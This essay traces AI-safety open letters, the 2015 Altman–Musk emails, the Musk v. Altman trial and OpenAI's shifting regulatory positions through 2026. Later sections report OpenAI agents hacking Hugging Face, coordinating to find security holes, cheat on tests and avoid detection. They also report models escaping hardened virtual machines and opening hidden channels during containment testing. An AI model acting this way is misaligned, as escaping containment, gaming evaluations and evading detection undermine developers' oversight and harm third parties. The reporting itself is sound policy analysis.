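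The weaker part of the letter is its last sentence, which calls for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The signatories did not define "offensive" or "meaningful human control". One supporter wrote in The Conversation (2015) that armies could still use any defensive technology they liked, but a weapon that guards a border can also be moved forward to attack. In January, Russell had co-written the agenda, which included the questions of how to define human control and whether anyone could enforce a ban. He had settled neither question when he helped announce the July letter. An open letter doesn't have to settle such questions, but diplomats would have had to do so before any country could comply.

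*Elon Musk joins the call for a ban on autonomous weapons* (Huddleston, 2015) reported the letter on 27 July. Russell and the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh presented it the next day at a major AI conference in Buenos Aires. More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people had signed by the time *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) appeared. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition seeking a ban, later quoted the institute's total of 20,171, and the institute's counter has since reached 34,378.

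Hassabis signed as a researcher and Musk as an "other endorser", according to the partial list of signatories in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons*. Hassabis's signature was an exception to the DeepMind founders' general silence about law. Two months later he told the BBC that it was too early to regulate AI, but he meant rules for a machine's goals and values, so the remark is consistent with supporting a ban on a particular kind of weapon. DeepMind had already ruled out military work, so he was asking governments to prohibit something his company said it would not do. The signature became more awkward in 2025, when Google dropped its own pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

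Suleyman signed a successor to the July letter in August 2017, though he is not among the prominent signatories of the original. In the 2017 letter, 116 founders and experts wrote to the United Nations about autonomous weapons. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*, named Musk and Suleyman among them, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017) also listed Hassabis. Morris noted that the group asked for a ban in its press release but was more cautious in the letter.

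### The statements of 2023 and 2025

The Future of Life Institute published a more demanding letter in March 2023. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people signed, including Musk. Altman did not, and complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

He had a point, because nobody had an agreed way to measure whether one model was more powerful than another. But his own 2015 essay had been vaguer about where stricter safeguards should begin. The pause would also have affected OpenAI first, because its competitors could have kept training until they caught up with GPT-4.

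Two months later Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which made no such demand. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, Sutskever and Amodei also signed it. Fortune reported that Musk did not, although the Center for AI Safety lists two co-founders of his company xAI as signatories.

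| | January 2015: research | July 2015: weapons ban | March 2023: pause | May 2023: extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | – | – | No | Yes |
| Musk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hassabis | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Legg | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Suleyman | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Sutskever | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Amodei | – | – | – | Yes |
| Brockman | – | – | – | – |

A dash means that the name is not among the prominent signatories, which doesn't rule out a signature further down the list.

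In the extinction statement, unlike the January letter, the heads of AI companies named the worst possible outcome of their own work, but the statement was just as undemanding. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, explained the lack of detail to Fortune by saying that people might object to small points in a longer text. Fortune's writer, David Meyer, thought it appealed to people like Altman because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do. Both explanations can be true, because a text that commits nobody to anything is easy to sign whatever the signer's motives.

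A signature can be a poor guide to what a founder will say in public. Suleyman signed the extinction statement in May 2023, but by September he was again dismissing the existential threat as a distraction. Perhaps he changed his mind, or he may have thought the subject deserved some attention but was getting far too much, though it is hard to see how something can be both a global priority and a distraction.

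In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. More than 134,000 people have signed it, but none of the eight people in the table is known to have done so. Their absence means more here than in January 2015, when a busy person could easily have missed a letter about research priorities. By 2025 most of them were running or advising companies that the prohibition would have stopped from building the most advanced systems they were working towards.

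## What did Altman and Musk say to each other in private in 2015?

Altman told Musk in May 2015 that nobody could stop AI and that someone other than Google should build it first. He promised that his proposed lab would support regulation. A month later he suggested holding back a public letter about regulation until the lab was under way, and Musk agreed. No copy of that letter has surfaced.

The emails are public because Musk later sued Altman and OpenAI. Both sides quote the same messages, so the wording is not in doubt, but each side chose which messages to emphasise.

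### 25 May: "someone other than Google"

Altman wrote to Musk on the evening of 25 May, less than three months after publishing his proposals for AI laws. *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, from Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that publishes company emails found in court records, includes the exchange. Altman had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and wrote, "I think the answer is almost definitely not." If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

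Altman asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the American programme that built the atomic bomb. He expected to attract many of the top 50 or so people in the field. A non-profit would hold the technology so that it "belongs to the world", but the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". He ended by promising, "Obviously we'd comply with/aggressively support all regulation." Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

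Altman had already written in *The Software Revolution* that nobody could stop technological progress. Even if he was right, another lab would help only if it was safer than Google and the competition didn't make both of them hurry. If Google would have needed 20 years on its own and a rival cut that to 15, the world would lose five years of safety research, whichever lab won. Altman did not discuss this in the email or explain what was wrong with Google.

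Every company has to comply with the law, so the significant part of Altman's promise was to "aggressively support" regulation. He almost certainly did not mean "all regulation" literally, because that would include badly written laws. Even so, the promise went further than his March essay, in which he wanted rules to slow innovation as little as possible. He was also writing to Musk, a possible backer who had publicly favoured oversight.

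### 24 June: a plan for the lab

Altman sent Musk a five-point plan on 24 June. Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* prints it in full apart from three blacked-out names. The lab's mission would be to "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". Altman wrote that spreading the technology among many people seemed safest. He added that "safety should be a first-class requirement", but did not say what that would involve.

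The lab would begin with seven to ten people in a spare Y Combinator building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". A board of five would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk and three people whose names were hidden in the first version. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Field's list of trial exhibits for The Verge, identifies them as Bill Gates, eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

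All five proposed board members had made their names in technology or investment, and none was an AI researcher or a public official. Altman wanted to distribute the power of AI widely, yet under his proposal five wealthy men would decide the hard cases. He did suggest that whoever ran the team probably shouldn't sit on the board, which would separate management from oversight.

Altman had also changed his mind about pay. In May he had wanted to reward the staff if the project worked, which would have given them a reason to rush. He now proposed a competitive salary and shares in Y Combinator, so that their financial gain would be "uncorrelated to what they build". This was one of the more practical safety measures in the plan, because researchers could delay a dangerous system without giving up a large payout.

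Altman asked Musk to visit about once a month, or at least to support the lab in public, which would help with recruitment. Musk replied late that night, "Agree on all".

### The regulation letter

Altman's fifth point concerned "the regulation letter", which he didn't explain, so Musk must already have known about it. Musk's lawyers, Toberoff and Parkkinen, wrote in their *Complaint* (2024) that Altman asked Musk in early March 2015 to help with an open letter to the US government about the need for regulation to make AI safe. They said Musk agreed and the two began drafting it and asking Musk's contacts in technology and AI to sign. If the date is right, Altman was working on the letter at about the time he published *Machine intelligence, part 2*.

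In June, Altman proposed to "wait for this to get going", meaning the lab, and then release the letter himself. His accompanying message would say that, now they were building AI, he had been thinking about "what sort of constraints the world needs". He was happy to leave Musk off as a signatory, and he suspected that more people would support the letter once it was out.

Field took this to mean that the lab would write a letter. But the letter seems to have been more personal, because Altman wrote "I can just release it", and he and Musk were apparently already working on it. It is less clear why Altman offered to leave Musk's name off. Musk may have had doubts about signing, or Altman may simply have been giving him a way out. Musk had already signed the January letter, but that one called for research, not laws.

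In March, Altman was an investor asking governments to regulate other people's work. If the letter came out after the lab existed, he would be asking for rules that also applied to his own work, which could make the request more convincing. But the lab would already be hiring and doing research before the letter started any debate about rules, and Altman would have a stake in those rules. He gave no release date, and "get going" could mean anything from hiring the first researcher to announcing the lab.

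Musk's lawyers stated in the *Complaint* that the letter "was published on October 28, 2015". This is probably a mistake. No such letter from that date has turned up, but the Future of Life Institute's website wrongly gives that date for its January letter. The lawyers may well have seen the date there and assumed that the January letter was the one Altman meant. But the January letter came out about two months before Altman is supposed to have approached Musk, so it cannot be the one he meant.

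Musk's amended lawsuit, filed in November 2024, describes the drafting of the letter in March. Business Insider's *Read the casual emails between Elon Musk and Sam Altman* (2024) repeats that account and does not mention publication. No draft has come to light, so it is impossible to compare the letter with Altman's published proposals or to tell who had agreed to sign it. Altman most likely never released the letter, though a draft could still exist in somebody's files.

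Musk's lawyers said that, besides the letter to the government, he contacted President Barack Obama in 2015 to discuss AI, "but regulation never came".

### October and November: who could release dangerous technology

In July, Musk had dinner with Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others to discuss the project. In its answer to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) said they mainly discussed whether a new lab could catch up with DeepMind and stay competitive. Altman and Brockman began recruiting straight afterwards.

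By October, Altman and Musk were discussing a $100 million commitment. Altman proposed a Safety Board that would start with the two of them and perhaps add three more people over the following year. He called it the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. Musk replied that governance was critical because he did not want to fund something that went "in what turns out to be the wrong direction".

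On 20 November, Altman sent Musk a more formal version, which OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. The lab's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule.

| 2015 | Body | Members | What it would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
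| 24 June | Governance board | Altman, Musk, Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz | How to use the technology for the good of the world in unclear cases |
| October | Safety Board | Altman and Musk, with perhaps three more later | Whether to release anything that could be dangerous |
| 20 November | Board of directors | Altman, Musk, Sutskever and two outsiders | Whether to release technology that might endanger humanity |

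Under the November rule, the board could block a release, a power that DeepMind's founders never publicly claimed for their ethics board. Mentioning the rule in contracts would also have made it harder for a researcher to ignore. But the founders would have been judging their own work. They would have held three of the five seats and elected the two outsiders, so if consent needed only a simple majority, they could have approved a release on their own.

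The rule also covered only releases, so a system that escaped from the lab's computers or manipulated its developers could do harm before anybody asked the board for permission. Altman knew about this danger, because he had raised the idea of airgapped computers in March, but he didn't address it in the November email. He also didn't specify who would decide that a technology might endanger humanity and therefore needed the board's consent.

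Musk did not comment on the rule in his reply. He wanted the lab to be independent of Y Combinator, and thought that combining a non-profit salary with Y Combinator stock "muddies the alignment of incentives". He suggested that a standard C corp (an ordinary American company with shareholders) alongside a non-profit would probably be better. In another email that month, he preferred an "independent, pure play 501c3", a tax-exempt charity.

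That second email also shows how involved Musk had become. Field quotes him as writing that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". He offered as much of his time as would be useful, even if SpaceX and Tesla got less of it, and said he could not be "lukewarm". His first idea for the lab's name was Freemind, meant as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach".

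Altman and his colleagues incorporated OpenAI as a non-profit in Delaware on 8 December. Both sides in the lawsuit quote its founding certificate, which committed OpenAI to technology that would "benefit the public". The passages they quote contain no rule about dangerous releases, but Altman had promised to put such a rule in the bylaws, a separate document.

### Musk's quarrel with Larry Page

Musk's account of why OpenAI exists is more personal. He testified in April 2026 that the company grew out of an argument in which Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly favours humans over other forms of intelligence, in this case digital ones (Fortune, 2026). Musk was suing OpenAI when he testified and had founded a competitor, so he had an interest in presenting himself as humanity's defender.

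Big Think places the argument in the summer of 2015, a few weeks before the dinner about the new lab, but Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, places it in 2013. If it happened in 2015, Altman had probably already proposed a lab to beat Google, in which case the insult can't have been the origin of the idea, although it might have made Musk keener to take part. The 2013 date fits better with another part of Musk's account. His lawyers say that he learned at the end of that year of Google's plan to buy DeepMind, and that he tried to stop the sale.

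Musk may also have argued with Page more than once, and people may since have merged the arguments into one. His distrust of Google is easier to establish than the story about the insult, because he expressed it in emails long before the lawsuit.

### How the emails became public

Musk first sued in a California state court at the end of February 2024, and the June email became public with that case. OpenAI responded on 5 March by publishing some of his emails. According to Metz and Ghaffary (2024), it used them to show that he had supported a for-profit structure and had insisted on raising billions of dollars. Musk dropped the case, then filed a new one in federal court in August, and his lawyers quoted the May email in that filing. OpenAI published more messages that December, and the 2026 trial made others public, including the October exchange about a Safety Board.

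Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman had deceived him. The *Complaint* quotes Altman's promise to support regulation. It also quotes the parts of Altman's June email about the mission and the foundation, but leaves out the proposal to delay the regulation letter, which Musk had agreed to.

OpenAI was selective too. In its 2025 answer, it described Altman's first approach in May using a quotation about "individual empowerment" from the June email, and left out the promise about regulation and the remark about Google. In its 2024 post, under the heading for November 2015, it highlighted Musk's preference for a company with shareholders but not his email that month proposing a charity. It printed the full 20 November exchange underneath, however, so readers could see that he also objected to Y Combinator stock.

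Musk's lawyers wrote that he wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially" philanthropic. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints fuller notes of the 2017 call they were quoting, in which Musk asked how to "transition from non-profit" to some kind of company that was still essentially philanthropic. The fuller notes support OpenAI on this point, but OpenAI also chose which notes to print.

Redactions can also hide important information. The three names concealed in the June email, for example, showed that Altman's proposed board had no AI researchers. OpenAI's 2024 post blacks out whole lines of some later messages, and readers can't tell whether those lines concerned safety, money or somebody's private life. Much of the discussion also took place by phone or over dinner, so the lack of a longer reply from Musk about the regulation letter is weak evidence that he had nothing more to say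 about it.

### The trial and the verdict

The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust by turning OpenAI towards profit and had unjustly enriched themselves. He wanted $150 billion for charitable purposes and Altman's removal from OpenAI's board. Altman and OpenAI replied that they had never promised to keep the company a non-profit forever, and that Musk had sued because he could not control it.

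On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The legal time limit was three years. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Fortune reported that she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

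OpenAI won because Musk filed his claims too late, so the jury did not decide whether anyone had betrayed OpenAI's founding mission. Even a ruling on his main claims would have addressed OpenAI's charitable purpose and who profited from it, not whether Altman had kept his promise to "aggressively support all regulation".

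## How do OpenAI's later policy positions compare with Altman's 2015 proposals?

In 2023 OpenAI asked for stricter regulation than Altman had proposed in 2015. It then resisted several laws, and in 2026 it began asking Congress for mandatory safety rules. It has not consistently held any of the seven positions in the table. By late 2026 it again supported three of them, and it supported or practised weaker versions of the other four.

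| Altman in 2015 | OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | OpenAI in 2026 | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new agency | A licensing agency in 2023, but not in 2025 | More money and authority for an existing agency, which could test models but not block them | Narrowed |
| Companies show regulators what their systems can do | Compulsory tests in 2023, voluntary data sharing in 2025 | Compulsory government tests before release | Returned to |
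| Isolated development, required by law | A ban on models that could copy themselves and escape (2023) | Training without live internet access, as company policy | Narrowed |
| Human approval of each round of self-improvement | A possible limit on yearly growth in capability (2023) | Measurement of progress, human supervision and shared rules on when to slow or stop | Narrowed |
| Outside review | Independent audits in 2023, opposition to a bill that included them in 2024 | Yearly audits and regular technical assessments | Returned to |
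| Public money for safety research | Not a main request | Money for government testing and grants for outside assessors | Narrowed |
| Modest regulation would not cost the US its lead | Regulation must not slow American companies (2025) | Strong national rules help the US to lead, but differing state rules do not | Returned to, for national rules |

In 2023, Altman first asked for an agency that could take away a company's licence. OpenAI later dropped that idea and has not revived it. This is the clearest reversal, but it is not in the table because Altman's request came after 2015.

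### Licences and inspections

Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether AI tools should need a licence, as nuclear power plants do. "We've been calling for this," Altman replied, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. Graham suggested that the licensing agency should also be able to take a licence away, and Altman said that this should "clearly" be one of its powers. The industry did not all share Altman's view, as IBM's witness saw no need for a new agency.

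Altman also told Senator John Kennedy that models should have to pass specific tests before release, and that experts from outside both the company and the agency should audit them, according to HYGO News. SecurityWeek reported that he wanted the agency to block models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", that is, copy themselves and escape from their developer's computers. In 2015 he had not specified the new agency's powers.

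Six days after the hearing, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever described an international version in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They expected the most powerful projects to eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new body could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict how widely companies deployed them. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it enforce the rules. Such tracking would not have made sense to Altman in early 2015, when he thought laptops might be enough to develop powerful AI.

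They also suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast AI capability grew each year, but they did not propose a specific limit or a way to measure capability. For example, if some measure of capability would otherwise double every year, limiting its growth to 50 per cent a year would leave it at about 7.6 times its starting level after five years, instead of 32 times.

The three founders wanted to exempt models below "a significant capability threshold" from licences and audits. They thought the risks of the systems then on the market were similar to those of other internet technologies, so the exemption would apparently have covered GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The exemption is hard to reconcile with Altman's answer to Graham, who had asked about the tools OpenAI was already creating, but it fits Altman's 2015 essays, which were about superhuman machines.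 However, asking for strict rules on future systems put little burden on OpenAI in 2023, while European legislators were writing rules for products it already sold.

### The EU AI Act and SB 1047

In a 2022 submission to European Union officials negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI argued that its language model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he withdrew the remark within days. In Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, the journalist Casey Newton describes OpenAI's efforts as lobbying to weaken the Act. OpenAI's argument about GPT-3 was consistent with the exemption it wanted for less capable systems, but Altman had told Musk in 2015 that their lab would "aggressively support all regulation".

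OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047 in 2024 is harder to reconcile with what Altman had told the Senate. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill did not require a licence, so in that respect it was milder than Altman's request.

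Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's sponsor in August 2024 that the federal government should handle these risks. He also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

Kwon's warning about engineers leaving California does not directly contradict Altman's 2015 claim that the United States would keep its lead under a little regulation, because an engineer who moves to Texas is still in the United States. OpenAI had also supported Kwon's preference for federal rules by recently endorsing a Senate bill to make the government's AI Safety Institute permanent in law, but the institute's standards would have been voluntary. After the veto, no American statute required the audits and tests that Altman had asked for in 2023.

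### Asking for relief from state laws

In early 2025 the White House asked for suggestions for a national AI plan. OpenAI's main request that March was federal preemption, a national rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides*, OpenAI wanted relief from the "781 and counting" AI bills that state legislators had proposed that year. In return, companies would voluntarily share data with the federal government.

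OpenAI reasonably complained that complying with dozens of different state laws would take a lot of paperwork, but most proposed bills never become law. The trade also favored the companies, because state rules would lose their force and companies could choose what to share. In 2015 Altman had wanted governments to observe AI companies as part of regulating them, rather than in exchange for letting them avoid regulation.

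Altman testified to the Senate again on 8 May 2025. He said the United States needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and Fortune (2025) called the testimony "worlds away" from his appearance in 2023. He also told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for America's lead, although he had requested something very close to that requirement two years earlier. In 2015 he had also wanted light rules, but he had accepted that they would slow development somewhat.

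### SB 53 and the subpoena

California's legislators tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a milder bill that required large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In August OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government.

That month a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode AI. Encode, a small non-profit, was campaigning for the bill, and OpenAI was trying to find out whether Musk was funding or directing its critics. Calvin accused OpenAI of using its lawsuit with Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics and undermine SB 53 (Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*).

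OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk, because Encode had filed a brief in his case against the company. But Calvin said the subpoena also demanded Encode's private messages about SB 53, which had little to do with whether Musk was paying for its work. Even if OpenAI did not intend to frighten anyone, a legal demand from a company of its size is a serious burden for a non-profit with a handful of staff.

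OpenAI had not endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it in September 2025, but a year later it listed the law among those it "has supported".

### The Illinois liability bill

In early 2026, according to Platformer, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would have protected it from liability when its models caused serious harm. The protection would have applied only if the company had published safety reports and had not caused the harm "recklessly or intentionally".

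Accident victims can usually win a lawsuit by showing that a company failed to take reasonable care. Under the Illinois bill, they would have had to show something worse, such as that the company knew about a serious danger and ignored it. A company that carelessly skipped a test might have escaped liability. Altman did not discuss lawsuits in 2015, so the bill did not contradict a specific proposal of his, but it would have weakened one of the few legal reasons for AI companies to be careful.

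OpenAI changed its position within about two months. In June it wrote that liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors", and it later supported SB 315, an Illinois bill that requires independent audits.

### Brockman's money

Brockman, OpenAI's president, became the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours the AI industry. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The group campaigned against Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a law on AI safety and transparency.

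The donations came from Brockman's own fortune, not OpenAI's, and are not direct evidence about Altman. They are relevant to Brockman's record, because he had put his name to the 2023 call for international inspections. His donations are not clearly separate from the company's policy, though, because Goldman describes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, as a force behind the group. Brockman, OpenAI's president, had paid for attacks on the sponsor of the RAISE Act, which OpenAI later said it supported. Calvin told Goldman he hoped OpenAI would stop "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing".

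### The turn in early 2026

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper on how governments should prepare for superintelligence. Most of its ideas were economic, such as public wealth funds and a shorter working week, but it also suggested audits, incident reports and limits on how governments use AI. Anton Leicht, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, thought such large changes would never happen without a serious political effort and called the paper cover for "regulatory nihilism". Calvin was more positive and thought the paper was less vague than OpenAI's earlier ones.

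OpenAI's next document, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), was much more detailed. Published on 2 June, it is a blueprint for a federal law on frontier models, the most capable models of their time. According to Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint came out a day after a White House order on AI security and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders.

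The blueprint would require AI companies to test their models for serious dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. They would also have to publish their safety plans, hire an outside auditor every year, report critical incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small federal body that already tests some models by agreement, would become permanent. Once it had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release.

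OpenAI's later proposal goes further than Altman's 2015 idea that companies should show regulators their systems from time to time. Government experts would run the tests themselves, and certified outsiders would also examine powerful models that a company used only internally.

But CAISI could only recommend changes. OpenAI wrote that CAISI's role should be "not to approve or block deployments", and that companies could release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its testing deadline. OpenAI also asked Congress to give CAISI more money and staff, which would make missed deadlines less likely. CAISI would still be far weaker than the agency Altman had asked for in 2023, which could have taken away a company's licence.

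The US government was already holding back some releases. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), OpenAI agreed to offer its GPT-5.6 models to government-approved partners first. In June, the Commerce Department also restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, which Anthropic briefly had to withdraw.

### A US-led forum

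Altman told world leaders at the G7 summit in June, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine" (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Governments Must Lead on AI Governance*, 2026). On 1 July he proposed in the Financial Times a US-led international forum that would set standards and provide impartial analysis of AI's abilities and risks. Countries and companies that followed the rules would get access to the technology. Altman hoped the forum would also "guard against the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing".

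Access to advanced AI gives countries that need American models a reason to join, an incentive missing from Altman's 2015 proposals. The incentive is much weaker for a country such as China, which builds its own models. SiliconANGLE also pointed out that outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre. Altman named the IAEA as one precedent, but he described a body that sets standards, whereas OpenAI proposed one in 2023 that could carry out inspections.

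### Hugging Face and the call for mandatory rules

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. According to a letter from Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) to Altman, investigators found that the agents had set up a message board to coordinate while they looked for security holes and ways to cheat on performance tests. They discussed how to avoid detection, and some planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys. Researchers also found nearly 20,000 posts by agents on an abandoned German website, which would be more than 450 a day even over six weeks.

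Altman visited Congress on 29 July and said he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026), which linked the change to the rogue agents. Less than 15 months earlier, he had told senators that regulation must not slow American companies. His new position also went further than his 2015 essay, in which he wanted the rules to slow mainly "the bad guys".

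On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress to pass a law before it adjourned. He wrote that governments should set shared standards for when AI development should "slow or stop". He also endorsed four California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, chatbots for children, and checks on companies that make synthetic DNA. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills.

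The break-in can't have started OpenAI's change of policy, because the company had proposed mandatory tests and audits seven weeks before it disclosed the break-in. Lehane attributed the new endorsements to "the recent jump in capabilities", not to the break-in. But Shah (2026), in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, linked the September call to both the rogue agents and OpenAI's concern that AI could speed up its own development. The break-in probably made OpenAI more willing to support specific bills and to talk about slowing down.

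On the same day as Lehane's call, Blumenthal wrote a letter citing a New York Times report that OpenAI had set the terms of the outside investigation and given the investigators data on only one week of the agents' activity. He used the case to argue for a law requiring independent audits. An audit is much less useful if the company under investigation decides what the auditors see, though OpenAI may have had good reasons for the limits, such as protecting security details.

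### What the 2026 proposals would require

A bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill's requirements depend on the size of the developer (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill grew out of an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which OpenAI had called a productive step.

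| 2026 proposal | Main requirements | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's June blueprint | Safety plans, yearly audits, incident reports and government tests before release | Overrides state laws on the same frontier risks |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Federal safety rules for frontier developers and a permanent CAISI | Could override the California, New York and Illinois laws |
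| Altman's international forum (July) | Shared standards and expert analysis, with access to AI for those who follow the rules | Not part of the proposal |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Risk plans, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments | A single national standard in place of differing state rules |
| OpenAI's September call | Much the same as the blueprint, plus shared standards for slowing or stopping | State laws continue until Congress acts |

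Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, wrote that the September request included "pre-deployment evaluation gates". If OpenAI still meant the evaluations in its blueprint, "gates" is too strong, because under those evaluations companies could release a model whatever CAISI concluded.

The details of preemption matter because a weak federal law could replace stronger state ones. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the June draft could override all three existing state laws on frontier developers. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption meant the bill would do more harm than good as written. OpenAI's blueprint would preempt less, leaving states free to regulate subjects such as child safety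 and electricity. It was also a much fairer trade than OpenAI's March 2025 proposal, because companies would have to accept binding federal rules in return for preemption.

On 15 September Lehane said OpenAI supported the parts of the FRONTIER Act that require independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that this was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. It was the first time OpenAI had supported such a mandate in a particular bill, but Altman had already asked the Senate for independent audits in 2023.

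Congress did not move as quickly as OpenAI wanted. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman had hoped that people would agree on a regulatory strategy "quickly", because their political differences would seem small next to the difference between humans and machines.

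### Training without the internet

OpenAI changed its own practices faster than Congress changed the law. On 23 October 2026, it announced that it would no longer give frontier models internet access during training. The announcement followed what *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) called a series of incidents. The models now use a stored copy of the web, according to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026). They can still practise looking things up, but they can't send a message to a real website or break into one.

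This resembles the airgapped computers that Altman suggested in 2015 for development beyond an unspecified checkpoint. OpenAI's version is technically weaker, because a program on a fully airgapped computer would have no network route to find. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to keep a program confined. They also found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. OpenAI strengthened its defences before it resumed training.

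*Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes more safeguards that OpenAI has added. A central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, though an agent running one command a second could still run 35 commands in that time.

The legal difference is bigger than the technical one. Altman proposed isolation as a requirement governments could impose on every developer. OpenAI's rule is company policy, so it doesn't bind competitors, and OpenAI could relax it if training offline proved too slow. Neither the June blueprint nor Lehane's September call proposes that Congress require isolation. Under the blueprint, outside assessors would examine how companies secure and monitor their models, which might reveal poor containment, but companies would still be allowed to train models online.

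OpenAI cut off internet access only after its agents had broken into another company. But it was right to test its containment with capable models instead of assuming it worked. The escapes its models found partly support Altman's 2015 doubts about such safeguards.

### Self-improvement

OpenAI's blueprint says recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, may be the most important safety problem of the coming decade. Companies would have to measure their progress towards it and share appropriate figures with CAISI, and outside assessors would check them. In September Lehane wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", and that OpenAI wanted its automated AI researchers to work under human supervision.

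Altman's 2015 safeguard, human approval of every iteration, was more exact than "human supervision." That phrase could mean the same thing, but it could also describe someone who approved none of the 1,000 experiments an automated researcher ran overnight and only read a summary the next morning.

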